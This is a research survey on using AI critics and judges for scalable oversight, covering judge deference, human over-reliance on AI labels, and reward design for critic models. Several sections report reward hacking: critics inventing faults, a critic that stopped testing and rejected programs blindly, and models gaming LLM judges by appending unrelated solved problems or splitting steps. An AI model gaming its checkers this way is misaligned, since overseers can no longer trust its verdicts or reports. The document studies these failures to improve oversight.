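Since the third check requires reading, developers often give it to another model. But the second model may repeat the first one's misreading, particularly if the two had similar training. Both might overlook the flood in the engineer's report, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation. Lu and colleagues found a related problem when models judged solutions from their own family.

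The choice of judge also affects the results. Jeong's estimate of unsupportive citations fell from 15.9% to 10.6% when a model from a different family did the judging. In a study by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4's judgements matched the majority view of three doctors on 88% of 284 pairs of statements and sources. The doctors agreed with one another less often on average, so some of the disagreement probably comes from passages open to interpretation.

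Exact-match checks don't depend on a model. If two models produce the same misquotation, the program still won't find it in the document. This answers the objection for the first two checks, but by Jeong's figures most faulty citations in biomedicine now fail the third.

Exact matching can still make the third check easier. Once a program has found the passage, the second model only has to decide whether that passage contradicts one claim, which is a narrower task than judging whether the whole critique is right. The program can also show the surrounding paragraph so a person can check the model's reading. In the bridge example, one more sentence of context would have exposed the false refutation.

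## Do weaker judges check the critic's evidence or defer to it?

A critic's evidence helps a judge only if the judge checks it, for example by reading the paragraph around a quotation or running the code on an input that the critic says makes it fail. A judge who trusts the critic without checking is still relying on its verdict. Judges are most tempted to do this when the critic is stronger than they are, which is the usual situation in scalable oversight.

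### Weak models settling disputes between strong ones

Marro and colleagues, who require that a local excerpt be enough to check a witness, tested whether weak judges can settle disputes about mathematics. They used eight models, from the old GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2:

1. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, with its own answer.
2. The other seven models looked for faults in the question and in its author's answer. A single upheld objection removed the question.
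3. The other models answered the questions that remained. The model that had written a question then accepted each answer or named a fault in it.
4. If it named a fault, the two models could argue for up to five turns each, and the six uninvolved models voted. When the vote was not unanimous, people with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science decided.

The question writers objected to about 620 of 1,819 answers. The panels unanimously upheld 566 of these objections and unanimously rejected 10, and people decided the other 44. Judging from the published totals, people upheld about 27 of the 44, so they rejected a much larger share than the panels did.

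Marro and colleagues then let each of the eight models take the place of the human experts. They compared the resulting rankings of the models with the original ones, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the number of places each one moves. The lowest value was 0.976. With eight models, this is what happens when two neighbours swap places, because Σd² is then 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/504. No replacement judge did more than that to either ranking, and GPT-3.5 changed nothing.

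An unchanged ranking doesn't show that the judges decided individual objections correctly. People had settled only about 2% of the 1,897 results behind the ranking, so replacing them could not change much. Random mistakes also tend to cancel out. If a judge reverses a share e of the results at random, a model that deserves to win a share w of its contests will win

e + (1 − 2e)·w.

If a fifth of the results are reversed, a model that should win 90% of the time will win 74%, and one that should win 60% will win 56%, so their order stays the same. That doesn't help someone deciding whether to accept a particular proof, because the decision on that proof may be one of the wrong ones.

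To measure accuracy on individual critiques, Marro and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as a stand-in for the truth. By its judgement, GPT-3.5 answered only 16% of the questions correctly, but GPT-5.4 agreed with 95% of GPT-3.5's critiques. Marro and colleagues conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them. However, GPT-5.4 makes mistakes too, and the published scores suggest that the test was one-sided. They include an F1 score, which for one kind of verdict is

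F1 = 2h / (2h + a + b).

Here h is the number of cases in which the critic and GPT-5.4 both gave that verdict, a the number in which only the critic did, and b the number in which only GPT-5.4 did. The formula omits cases in which both gave the opposite verdict. With no such cases, 95.3% agreement would produce an F1 of 0.976, which is GPT-3.5's score. The other seven models fit the same pattern. Nearly all the agreement therefore came from one kind of verdict, and a critic that always gave that verdict would have scored at least as well.

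The panels may also have deferred to the models in the dispute. Marro and colleagues told the judges that a concession by the answering model confirmed the objection, so a judge could uphold an objection without checking the mathematics. In one dispute, the answer gave √(λ₁² + λ₂² + …) as the trace norm of an operator, a measure of its size based on its eigenvalues λ. The critic replied that this is the Hilbert–Schmidt norm. Anyone who knows the definitions can check this with eigenvalues 3 and 4, since the formula gives 5 and the trace norm is 7. The answering model conceded, and several judges cited the concession in their explanations. GPT-3.5 wrote that the objection was valid but voted against it, so the panel was not unanimous.

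### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared judges' verdicts with known results and examined whether the judges checked the critic's claims. A strong model solved a problem, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the strong model defended its own solution. In the debate version, a second copy of the strong model acted as critic and could agree or disagree with the solution. The judge always saw the whole problem and the solution, unlike the judges in the story experiments by Khan and colleagues.

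The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts. A judge that favours one verdict is penalised under this measure. If 75 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 75%, but its two F1 scores are 0.86 and 0, so its macro-F1 is 0.43.

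Adding a critic improved the judge's macro-F1 in three of five model pairs. Claude Opus then reviewed some of the judges' correct verdicts and recorded whether each judge had done its own checking, for example by tracing the program. The ranges in the table cover versions with and without the later speeches.

| Strong model / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Verdicts with checking, no critic | Verdicts with checking, critic present |
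|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | programs | +14.0 points | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 points | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 points | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | programs | +1.4 points (not significant) | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | programs | −0.2 points (not significant) | 61–67% | 25–53% |

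With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the first pair was 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the safer estimate.

The critics mainly helped the judges catch faulty solutions. In the three successful pairs, the judges accepted a faulty solution in 16% to 28% of all cases without a critic and in 8% to 19% with one. They rejected correct solutions about as rarely with a critic as without one.

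One programming problem asks for a tree with n points in which the subtree sizes add up to s. A point's subtree is the point itself and everything below it. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, from a tree with one point at the top and all the others directly below it. The proposed program accepted any s that was at least n and not too large. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample inputs and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge worked it out for itself and traced the program on n = 3 and s = 3. The program answers "Yes" and builds a tree with a total of 5, although no tree with three points has a total of 3.

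The gpt-oss judge had an equally good chance to catch an error in this program, which should print 1 when n is 0:

```python
m = 1
while m < n: m <<= 1
print(4 * m)
```

If n is 0, the loop never runs and the program prints 4. The critic named this input but predicted that the program would print 0. The judge wrote a table in which the program handles n = 0 as a special case and prints 1. The program has no such special case, but the judge approved it with 99% confidence. Running the program once on this input would have exposed the fault, even though the critic was wrong about the output.

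### What the five pairs can and can't show

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps a judge under two conditions:

- The critic is better at telling correct solutions from faulty ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution.
- The judge treats the critic's statements as claims to check, rather than as testimony to summarise.

All five strong models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, but two critic-judge pairs were still unsuccessful, so that advantage was not enough. In those two pairs, the critic was barely better than the judge, if at all.

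Both conditions held in the three successful pairs and failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show which one matters more. Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs. They also can't rule out gains of up to 3 to 5 points in the two unsuccessful pairs.

The critic's verdict alone might have produced most of the improvement. The three successful judges were wrong about 12%, 8% and 19% of the solutions, in the order of the table. If they had always copied their critics' verdicts, they would have been wrong about 11%, 9% and 22%. Checking the evidence made little difference to their overall accuracy, at least with these critics. Elasky and colleagues did not test judges that saw only "agree" or "disagree", so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from the evidence and how much from the verdict.

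The checking rates are also uncertain, because no person reviewed Claude's assessments and a judge may check something without writing it down. The gpt-oss judge seldom showed any checking when a critic was present, but it can't have simply copied the critic's verdicts, because it was wrong about 17% of the solutions and its critic was wrong about 20%.

In the three successful pairs, the speeches after the critic's opening rarely changed the judge's verdict, which was the same with or without them on 94% to 99% of solutions. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a solution, one independent critique and a judge may be enough, though they did not study whether later speeches are useful in training.

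Telling the judge to be more sceptical had mixed effects. The original prompt told judges to trace an example themselves, to distrust the author's defence and to reject a program only if they had a failing input. Removing these instructions raised the Qwen3.5-35B judge's macro-F1 by about 8 points when there was no critic, but lowered the gpt-oss judge's by 2 to 7 points. With the original prompt, the Qwen judge sometimes invented counterexamples. It rejected one correct program, claiming that a line overwrote the last item in a list, although the line before it prevented this.

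### What happens when people see the AI's label?

Human judges can also give too much weight to an AI system's conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) asked raters whether sentences written by Gemini were factually accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim, and gave a label and a confidence score. Its output resembled a critique, but it could also support the sentence.

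The main analysis covered the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. The assistant's labels were right for only 60.5% of these. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 raters each, either worked without help or saw different parts of the assistant's output.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI's label was right | Accuracy when the AI's label was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
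| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no significant change) |
| Label only | significantly higher than unassisted | no significant change |
| Label and confidence | significantly higher | significantly lower |
| Quotations, reasoning and label | 86% | significantly lower |
| Quotations, reasoning, label and confidence | 84% | significantly lower |
| Two full arguments for opposite labels | no significant change | no significant change |

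Only the raters who saw search results and quotations without a label were significantly more accurate overall than the unassisted group, by about four points. The complete output helped raters more when the AI was right, but it also misled them when the AI was wrong, which cancelled the gain. This happened even though Jain and colleagues had warned them that the assistant could be mistaken.

The label alone did no significant harm, but it became harmful when reasoning or a confidence score came with it. This suggests that a persuasive explanation can be as much of a problem as the verdict. The verbatim quotations may have stayed useful because an assistant can reach a wrong label from accurate sources.

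Jain and colleagues later repeated the experiment with the same pool of raters, who had become more practised. The raters' unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped them with the difficult sentences, and seeing the full output with a confidence score made them significantly less accurate than working alone.

### Hiding the AI's preferred answer

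Two experiments from 2026 offered raters several possible answers instead of one label. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) showed raters GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where the model had low confidence. The raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right, but on questions the model got wrong it rose by only 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The raters had mostly adopted correct suggestions rather than caught errors.

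In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tried harder to hide the model's preference. Their raters saw up to three possible answers in random order, with reasons but no confidence scores. The 3,957 items included factual questions, possible deception by AI systems and unsafe plans by AI agents. A committee of three raters decided each item.

When the AI model's own answer was wrong, committees were right 36.7% of the time without its suggestions and 20.6% with them. When the AI was right, its suggestions raised the committees' accuracy by 7.3 points. These effects nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy was 62.5% without suggestions and 61.7% with them. The AI was right 65.3% of the time. If both effects stayed the same, it would have to be right more than about 69% of the time for its suggestions to improve overall accuracy.

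Raters rarely found the correct alternative even when the order was hidden. When the model's first choice was wrong but another listed answer was correct, raters who picked a listed answer chose the correct one 11% of the time on a test of deception and 16% on a test of values. The wrong answers may have come with more convincing reasons.

Another form of help divided each item into smaller questions, and the AI filled in the answers it was confident about. On items the AI got wrong, committees' accuracy fell here too, from 36.2% to 21.8%. On one set of factual questions, the AI had already filled in 96% of the smaller answers, so raters were mostly reviewing its work and had little encouragement to check independently.

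Shi, Christ and colleagues describe these as observational comparisons, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the drop. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found no such drop, possibly because their raters were rarely right without assistance and so had few correct judgements to lose.

*Prompting in the Dark* (2025) reports that people who saw a language model's explanations for its labels agreed more with those labels and with each other. So if three reviewers reject a proof after reading the same critique, their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent rejections. Reviewers who edited CriticGPT's comments reported more invented problems than unaided reviewers did, perhaps because the comments swayed them in a similar way.

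### Which part should the judge see first?

The rater experiments suggest that judges should see the evidence before the critic's verdict, explanation and confidence score. For example, a review tool could first run `largest` on the critic's input and show "input [-3, -1], output 0" beside the programmer's request. It could then ask the judge whether the request allows negative numbers and what the output should be. It would show the critic's explanation and "Incorrect, 80% sure" only after the judge had answered.

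In this order, the judge starts with a quick check. Speed may matter, since *Prompting in the Dark* cites a cost-benefit account of over-reliance in which explanations do little good if checking them takes more effort than it seems worth.

The evidence should be on the same screen as the critique. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which evidence mattered most to participants, with or without explanations. People also engaged with sources much more when the evidence appeared beside the AI's output than when they were given the usual links. Participants found explanations useful for spotting where the system might be unreliable, which is a reason to show explanations later rather than remove them. *Show me the evidence* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, distinguishes remedies that make people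 consider the evidence themselves from those that help them understand how reliable the system is.

A judge could also record a first opinion before seeing any of the critique. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which deciding before seeing the AI's advice reduced over-reliance on it. This takes extra time, and a judge who can't assess a long proof may have no useful first opinion. For long proofs, it is more practical for the judge to rule on one of the critic's counterexamples before seeing its overall verdict.

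Hiding the verdict makes judges less accurate when the critic is usually right. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, raters who saw the complete output without a confidence score reached 86% accuracy on the sentences the AI had labelled correctly, compared with 79.3% for those who saw only the search results and quotations. Revealing the verdict later could recover some of this accuracy. If the tool records the judge's decision before and after the verdict appears, its developers can count how often seeing the verdict corrects a mistake and how often it causes one.

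A failing input also reveals the critic's verdict, because a critic is unlikely to submit one for a program it considers correct. The quotations in Jain and colleagues' experiment could support either label, so raters had to read them to learn which one they supported. A code reviewer could come closer to that setup by showing the tests the program passed as well as the one it failed. None of these experiments tested whether hiding the verdict improves human review of programs or proofs, so the evidence for hiding it in those cases is indirect.

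When a critic's counterexample can be executed, a tool should run it and give the model judge the result. The gpt-oss judge could then have read that the program prints 4 for n = 0 instead of guessing the output. When there is nothing to run, Elasky and colleagues suggest asking the judge to name the strongest check that would distinguish the author's account from the critic's. They haven't tested this, and the invented counterexamples show that a model can carry out such a check badly.

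In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal recommend testing any arrangement on a small set of cases with known answers before relying on it. Developers should measure whether the critic is more accurate than the judge alone, then read some transcripts to see whether the judge tests the critic's claims or only paraphrases them. They would need to repeat the trial as the judges change, because quotations helped Jain and colleagues' raters at first but stopped helping once the raters had more practice.

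## What happens when a critic is rewarded only for its verdict?

Developers training a critic also have to choose whether to reward its verdicts or its evidence. Reinforcement learning makes the kinds of attempts that score well more common, including any that do so for reasons the developers didn't intend.

The simplest rule rewards a critic when its verdict matches a known answer. This is easy to compute, but it also rewards a critic that rejects faulty work without finding the fault.

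### Correct scores for invented faults

Shao and colleagues trained the critic in DeepSeekMath-V2 on proofs that mathematicians had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The critic wrote an analysis of each proof and gave its own score s′. The reward compared this with the experts' score s:

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

They multiplied this by R_format, which was 1 if the analysis followed the required format and 0 if it didn't. Neither factor depends on whether the faults in the analysis are real. Suppose the experts gave a proof 0 because step 4 divides by zero. A critic that gives the proof 0 but objects to step 2, which is sound, earns the full reward of 1, the same as a critic that found the division by zero.

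To close this loophole, Shao and colleagues had experts grade the critic's analyses and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. It gives an analysis 0 if all the reported faults are invented and 0.5 if only some are. If they are all real, the analysis gets 1, or 0.5 if its wording is inaccurate or its score doesn't fit the faults it describes. The new reward is

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta.

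The table shows the effect for a proof that the experts scored 0, assuming the layout is right and the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

| Critic's analysis | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0, all reported faults real | 1 | 1 |
| Score 0, some faults real and some invented | 1 | 0.5 |
| Score 0, all faults invented | 1 | 0 |
| Score 1, no faults reported | 0 | 0 |

The meta-verifier checks only the faults that an analysis reports. Its instructions are to treat an analysis that reports none as reasonable, even if the proof is obviously wrong, and to leave the penalty to R_score. That works for the proof in the table. But if the experts gave a proof 0.5, a critic that approves it and reports no faults still earns 0.5, while one that gives the right score but invents a fault earns 0. A critic that suspects a minor error but can't find it therefore earns more by approving the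 proof than by inventing a fault.

On proofs set aside for validation, the average quality of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. Its scores stayed as accurate as before, so a test of its verdicts alone would have shown no improvement.

However, this gain was measured by the meta-verifier, whose scores the critic had been trained to raise. Part of the gain could come from analyses that score higher without being more accurate. Experts could have settled this by grading a fresh sample of analyses. They did grade the finished system's best proofs for the 2024 Putnam competition, which earned 118 of 120 points. That is good evidence that the training as a whole worked, but it doesn't show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

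Models that compare two answers have the same problem. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, asked models which of two sets of advertisements better met a request with a 100-character limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the set that people preferred. o3 identified that the other set broke the limit and never named the product. o3-mini cited the chosen set's emoji and its label "Under 100 Characters" as strengths, without checking whether the label was true.

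Wang, Liu and colleagues measured the share of the human judges' reasons that a model also gave. Training on choices alone lowered this share. When they multiplied the reward for the right choice by a reward for matching reasons, the share rose from 25% to 37%, and the trained model also chose more accurately on two other benchmarks. However, their measure gives no credit for identifying a real flaw that the human judges overlooked.

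### Using the meta-verifier to label new proofs

As DeepSeekMath-V2 got better at writing proofs, its mistakes became harder to find, and experts needed more time to score each one. Shao and colleagues therefore automated the scoring:

1. The critic analyses each new proof several times.
2. For every analysis that reports a fault, the meta-verifier makes several assessments. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm its findings.
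3. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof receives that score.
4. If no attempt produces a confirmed fault, the proof receives 1.
5. Any other proof goes to an expert or is left out.

This process relies on the idea behind OSVerify, that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one. The process replaced all human scoring in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues write that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgements, but they don't give a figure.

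The fourth step is the weakest. If the critic misses a fault on every attempt, the process labels the proof correct, and the next round of training rewards the critic for missing it again. More attempts make this less likely, but as with repeated votes, they don't help with a kind of fault the critic never notices.

The model that writes the proofs also learns to criticise them. When Shao and colleagues first asked it to write and assess a proof in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate critic easily found flaws. They changed its reward to

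0.76 × (proof's score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score × quality of its own analysis).

The model now earns 0 for presenting a worthless proof as correct, 0.24 for admitting that the proof fails and naming the real flaw, and 1 for a correct proof that it recognises as correct.

### A critic that stopped testing programs

In DeepSeekMath-V2, rewarding the critic only for its verdicts allowed it to invent faults. In *Beyond the Verdict*, this kind of reward also discouraged the critic from looking for real faults. Deng and colleagues trained their critic, Arbiter, on 20,000 programs written for programming contests, 85% of them faulty. Arbiter could run code to test each program before giving its verdict.

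In a diagnostic run, Deng and colleagues rewarded the critic only for correct verdicts. The reward rose during training, but accuracy on a separate validation set stayed between 56% and 58%. The critic went from running code or commands an average of 4.9 times per attempt to less than once, and the share of attempts with no testing rose from 45% to over 70%.

The mix of programs explains the shortcut. A critic that rejects every program in this mix is right about 85% of the time, so testing takes effort and adds little reward. Blind rejection would have earned much less reward on a collection with equal numbers of correct and faulty programs. Deng and colleagues did not test such a collection, so their run doesn't show that every verdict-only reward would fail this badly.

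Most of the critic's reward for rejecting a program depended on giving a working counterexample, rather than on the verdict alone.

| What the critic submits | Total reward |
|---|---|
| "Accepted" | 0 |
| A rejection with no input | 0.05 |
| A rejection with a script that runs but prints an illegal input | 0.10 |
| A rejection with a legal input that the program handles correctly | 0.20 |
| A rejection with an input that breaks the program | 0.95 |
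| The same, with the right type of failure named | 1.00 |

A fully proven rejection earns 20 times as much as a lucky guess. Over the training collection, a critic that rejected everything without submitting an input would average about 0.04, compared with 0.85 under the verdict-only reward. The small rewards for a working script and a legal input help a critic improve early in training, before it can break any programs.

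Arbiter also receives an extra 0.10 of reward for proving the official label wrong, which it does by finding a legal input that breaks a program the contest's tests accepted. In one case, a program used 0 to mean "no minimum has been set", although 0 was also a permitted minimum. Arbiter's test required a one-element list with a minimum of 0. The list [0] is a correct answer, but the program reported that no answer existed. A verdict-only reward would have treated Arbiter's rejection of the program as a mistake.

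### How much did the new reward help?

With the same tools, the model produced working counterexamples for 40.6% of the faulty test programs before training and 62.7% after. Its verdict accuracy on USACO-Judge, which mixes correct and faulty programs, rose from 71.4% to 87.4%, even though a correct rejection by itself earned almost no reward.

Arbiter attempted counterexamples for more of the faulty programs, and a larger share of its legal inputs broke them. On the harder USACO-Judge problems, 83% of the programs it accepted were correct, up from 59%. Learning to break programs probably helped, because a serious but unsuccessful attempt to break a program is some evidence that it works.

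These gains are relative to the untrained critic. Deng and colleagues reported only validation results for the verdict-only run, so the size of the difference between the two rewards on the final tests is unknown. The verdict-only critic probably would not have done as well, given its flat validation accuracy and the collapse in testing.

Verdict accuracy can also fall when the reward favours evidence. During one stretch of training, the critic kept breaking about 60% of faulty programs, but its verdict accuracy fell from 74.8% to 57.8%. Its responses had grown so long that many attempts ran out of time before it submitted anything. Deng and colleagues responded by penalising unusually long successful attempts during some phases of training. When they applied the penalty throughout training, the critic eventually tested less and found fewer counterexamples.

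### Why "accepted" remains a guess

When Arbiter accepts a program that the official tests also accept, it receives a reward of 1.00 without having to give any evidence. Deng and colleagues couldn't ask for a counterexample in this case because a correct program has none.

Arbiter checked some programs thoroughly before accepting them. For one that tracked the best square region in a grid, it compared the results with those of a brute-force solution on 100,000 random inputs. It then calculated the most operations the program could need and timed it at 0.088 seconds on a large input. But it would have earned the same reward for guessing the same verdict after reading only the first line.

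This gives the critic an incentive to accept a program whenever it fails to find a counterexample. Let q be the critic's estimated probability that the program is correct, and suppose the only legal input it has found is harmless. Accepting the program earns q on average, while rejecting it with that input earns 0.20 × (1 − q), so accepting is better whenever q is above 1/6. Even if the critic estimates an 80% chance that the program is faulty, q is 0.20, and accepting still maximises its expected reward.

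Deng and colleagues tried subtracting 0.5 from the critic's reward when it accepted a faulty program, which raises the break-even point in this calculation from 17% to 41%. As expected, the critic became more cautious. On the harder USACO-Judge problems, the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 77.8% to 81.0%, but the share of correct programs that it accepted fell from 76.7% to 62.9%. They left the penalty out of the final version because false alarms can also do harm, for example when someone uses the critic to pick the best of several programs.

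### Were the explanations right too?

Arbiter's reward did not depend on whether its written diagnosis was correct, so three competitive programmers checked 400 of the diagnoses by hand. They judged 332 correct, 65 incorrect and 3 too vague to be useful, and their initial labels all agreed. Of the correct diagnoses, 169 were about programs without bugs and 163 identified a real bug.

Among diagnoses that came with a counterexample, excluding programs that didn't compile, the counterexample worked for 71.6% of the correct diagnoses and 10.3% of the incorrect or vague ones. Deng and colleagues take this to support using counterexamples as a proxy for diagnosis quality.

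But part of the gap comes from how the programmers labelled the diagnoses. When Arbiter reported a bug in a program that had passed the official tests, they counted the diagnosis as correct only if a working counterexample exposed the bug. Of the 68 incorrect or vague diagnoses, 37 were reports of this kind with no working counterexample. Their counterexamples failed by definition, which lowers the 10.3%. Labelling the diagnoses before running the inputs would have been a fairer test.

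The audit also covered only the trained critic, so it can't show whether rewarding counterexamples improved the explanations or whether they were already this good.

Arbiter's diagnoses were more useful than its counterexample scripts for repairing programs. Deng and colleagues gave two models faulty programs and let them revise each one up to eight times. All the feedback included Arbiter's verdict, and some also included the diagnosis, the script, or both. The diagnosis led to better programs than the script in 10 of 12 comparisons. On the hardest problems, programs revised with the diagnosis scored 3.3 to 6.7 points higher out of 100. Adding the script to the diagnosis did not consistently help.

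In one diagnosis, Arbiter explained that a program updated a record before looking up its previous owner, so it found the new owner instead. Arbiter advised doing the look-up first. A failing input alone would have shown only that the program printed "0 0 0" instead of "2 0 0". Of the 163 diagnoses that identified a real bug, 134 pointed to specific code, and 88 of those also stated how to fix the bug.

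The comparison was somewhat unfair to the counterexamples. The models received a script that prints the failing input, but not the input itself or the program's output on it. The diagnosis was supposed to explain why the input caused a failure, so it often contained the useful part of the counterexample. Many reviews had no script because Arbiter had accepted the program or found that it didn't compile.

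A judge has to decide whether a fault exists, which a failing input can settle, but a model repairing its own program has to find the fault. It can act on a plausible explanation because the next version will be tested anyway.

### Training the critic against the author

Arbiter learned from a fixed collection of programs. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a critic together with the model it criticised. This method suits tasks with too many requirements to check one by one, such as writing a biography in which every fact must be true.

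Since one failure is enough to spoil the work, the critic looks for the requirement that the work is most likely to violate:

1. The author model writes a biography or a program.
2. The critic names one likely fault, either a suspicious fact or an input that might break the program.
3. An external validator checks the fact against Wikipedia or runs the program on the input.
4. If the fault is real, the critic earns 1 and the author 0. If it isn't, the author earns 1 and the critic 0.

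The critic never gives an overall verdict, so it can't earn anything by guessing one.

One training method raised the share of facts supported by Wikipedia from 65.3% to 88.9% in eight-sentence biographies written by an 8-billion-parameter model. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% but needed nearly six times as many checks during training. On programming tasks, the first method did slightly better on average than training on a fixed set of tests, while running less than 3% as many tests.

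One example shows how the critic improved. A function was supposed to resize a drawing canvas and fill the new area with empty pixels, but it returned a blank canvas. The untrained critic suggested testing it on an empty canvas, which has no drawing to erase. The trained critic suggested enlarging a filled 2 × 2 canvas to 3 × 3, which exposes the problem. The specification doesn't explicitly say that the old drawing must be kept, so even this test depends on how the specification is interpreted.

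Wu and colleagues also tested which parts of the method mattered, using a 4-billion-parameter model. When they replaced the validator's answers with random ones, the share of supported facts was slightly below that of the untrained model. When they kept the real validator but stopped training the critic, the share reached 82.5%, compared with 81.7% for the full method. The author model reached this higher share by writing fewer facts. It averaged 17.8 correct facts per biography, compared with 21.6 under the full method and 19.6 before training.

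The programming experiments showed the same pattern. As the author model learned to avoid the frozen critic's usual tests, the share of those tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the share for the critic that kept training stayed above 39%. A fixed critic may therefore gradually seem less useful, or the author model more reliable, when the author model has only learned what the critic tends to check.

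### What can a critic exploit in its checker?

Each of these methods relies on a checker, and during training the critic has many thousands of chances to find the checker's weaknesses. The critic can end up learning mainly to exploit a checker error that would rarely matter in ordinary use.

In the biography task, a critic could earn easy rewards by attributing a false statement to the text and then refuting it. A check against Wikipedia would show that the statement was false, even though the author never made it. To block this, Wu and colleagues require the critic to name the sentence that contains the error, and the validator first checks that the alleged fact appears there.

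Their validator for programs left another gap. It counted an input as valid if a reference solution returned a result for it, without checking whether the problem allowed that input. The reference solutions, which also came from a model, passed nearly all the available tests, but a critic could still be rewarded for finding an illegal input or a case that the reference solution got wrong. Arbiter's checker was stricter because experienced programmers had written a validator for each problem in its USACO-Judge benchmark.

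When the checker is a language model, the critic can also exploit how the model reads. Examples of this come from training models to solve problems, where a model that judges the solutions supplies the reward. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, describe several:

- Some models added an unrelated problem that they had already solved to the end of their answer. The judging model graded the added problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on real tests fell almost to zero.
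- When part of the reward depended on the share of correct steps, models split simple operations into many trivial steps. One wrong step in 4 gives a share of 75%, but one in 40 gives 97.5%.
- Under a different formula, models put the whole solution into a single step, so that one favourable judgement earned the full step reward.
- When the reward depended on agreement among a model's own answers, the model eventually learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

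A critic could learn similar tricks. If its reward were the share of its comments that the checker upheld, it could hide an invented fault among dozens of true but trivial remarks. DeepSeekMath-V2's rule limits this because a single invented fault halves the quality score, no matter how many real faults the critic also reports. Rewarding several copies of a critic for agreeing with each other could teach them all to report the same invented fault.

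Rahman and colleagues blocked the first trick with a rule allowing only one final answer. Another remedy is to give the checking model less to decide. Kong and colleagues trained a critic of proofs with a meta-verifier that compares each analysis with the faults experts found in the same proof. A persuasive account of an imaginary fault should be less effective against a checker that has the experts' findings.

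Some evidence can be checked without a model. In *OmniVerifier-M1*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained critics to decide whether an image matches its description. One version explained each mismatch in words, and a small language model compared the explanation with a known correct one. The other drew a box around the mismatch, and a formula divided the area where this box overlapped the correct one by the total area the two covered. Both versions improved by almost the same amount, and the formula was about a thousand times faster to compute than the language model's comparison.

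Accuracy rose by only one or two percentage points in both versions, so the experiment is a weak test of which kind of evidence is more useful for training. A box also shows only where the critic looked, and the critic might draw it in the right place for the wrong reason. But wording can't influence the formula, so using it removes one way to cheat.

Zhang and colleagues disagree with Shao and colleagues about how to combine the rewards. When the rewards are multiplied, a critic learns nothing from locating a fault correctly if its verdict is wrong. In the image experiments, multiplying them barely improved the verdicts, and training the two skills on separate examples worked better. The results for DeepSeekMath-V2 are consistent with the weak effect on verdicts, since its multiplied reward improved the analyses but not the scores. But Wang, Liu and colleagues improved both by multiplying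 the rewards. Separate rewards also partly bring back the original problem, because on examples that reward only the verdict, a critic can again be right without finding the fault.

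## What follows when the critic offers no evidence?

Sometimes a critic gives no counterexample, either because it searched and found none or because it rejects the work without being able to name a fault. In both cases, the reader has nothing to check and has to rely on the critic's verdict.

### When a search finds nothing

Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that 30% of solutions are faulty and that a bogus witness passes for 1% of the correct ones. Let d be the critic's detection rate, the share of faulty solutions for which it finds a valid witness. With p for the share of solutions that are faulty and f for the share of correct ones with a bogus witness, Bayes' rule gives

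P(faulty | no witness) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

| Detection rate | Chance of a fault after an empty search |
|---|---|
| 9% | 28% |
| 60% | 15% |
| 90% | 4% |

In early 2025, the best model found counterexamples for about 9% of the programs in REFUTE, so its failure to find one was almost no evidence that a program was correct.

A counterexample that passes its check is equally good evidence whoever found it, but a critic's failure to find one is only informative to the extent that the critic is skilled and searched hard. A dishonest critic can choose not to search, and even an honest one may not search unless asked. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) tested 15 models on problems with flawed premises, and most pointed out the flaw far more often when told to check for errors. Without that instruction, o4-mini pointed out the flaw only 4% of the time.

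### Planting faults to measure the detection rate

Developers can estimate d by planting known faults in sound work and counting how many the critic finds. The estimate needs a fairly large sample. If a critic finds 45 of 50 planted faults, d could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%, and the chance that work has a fault when the critic finds none could be anywhere from 8% down to 2%.

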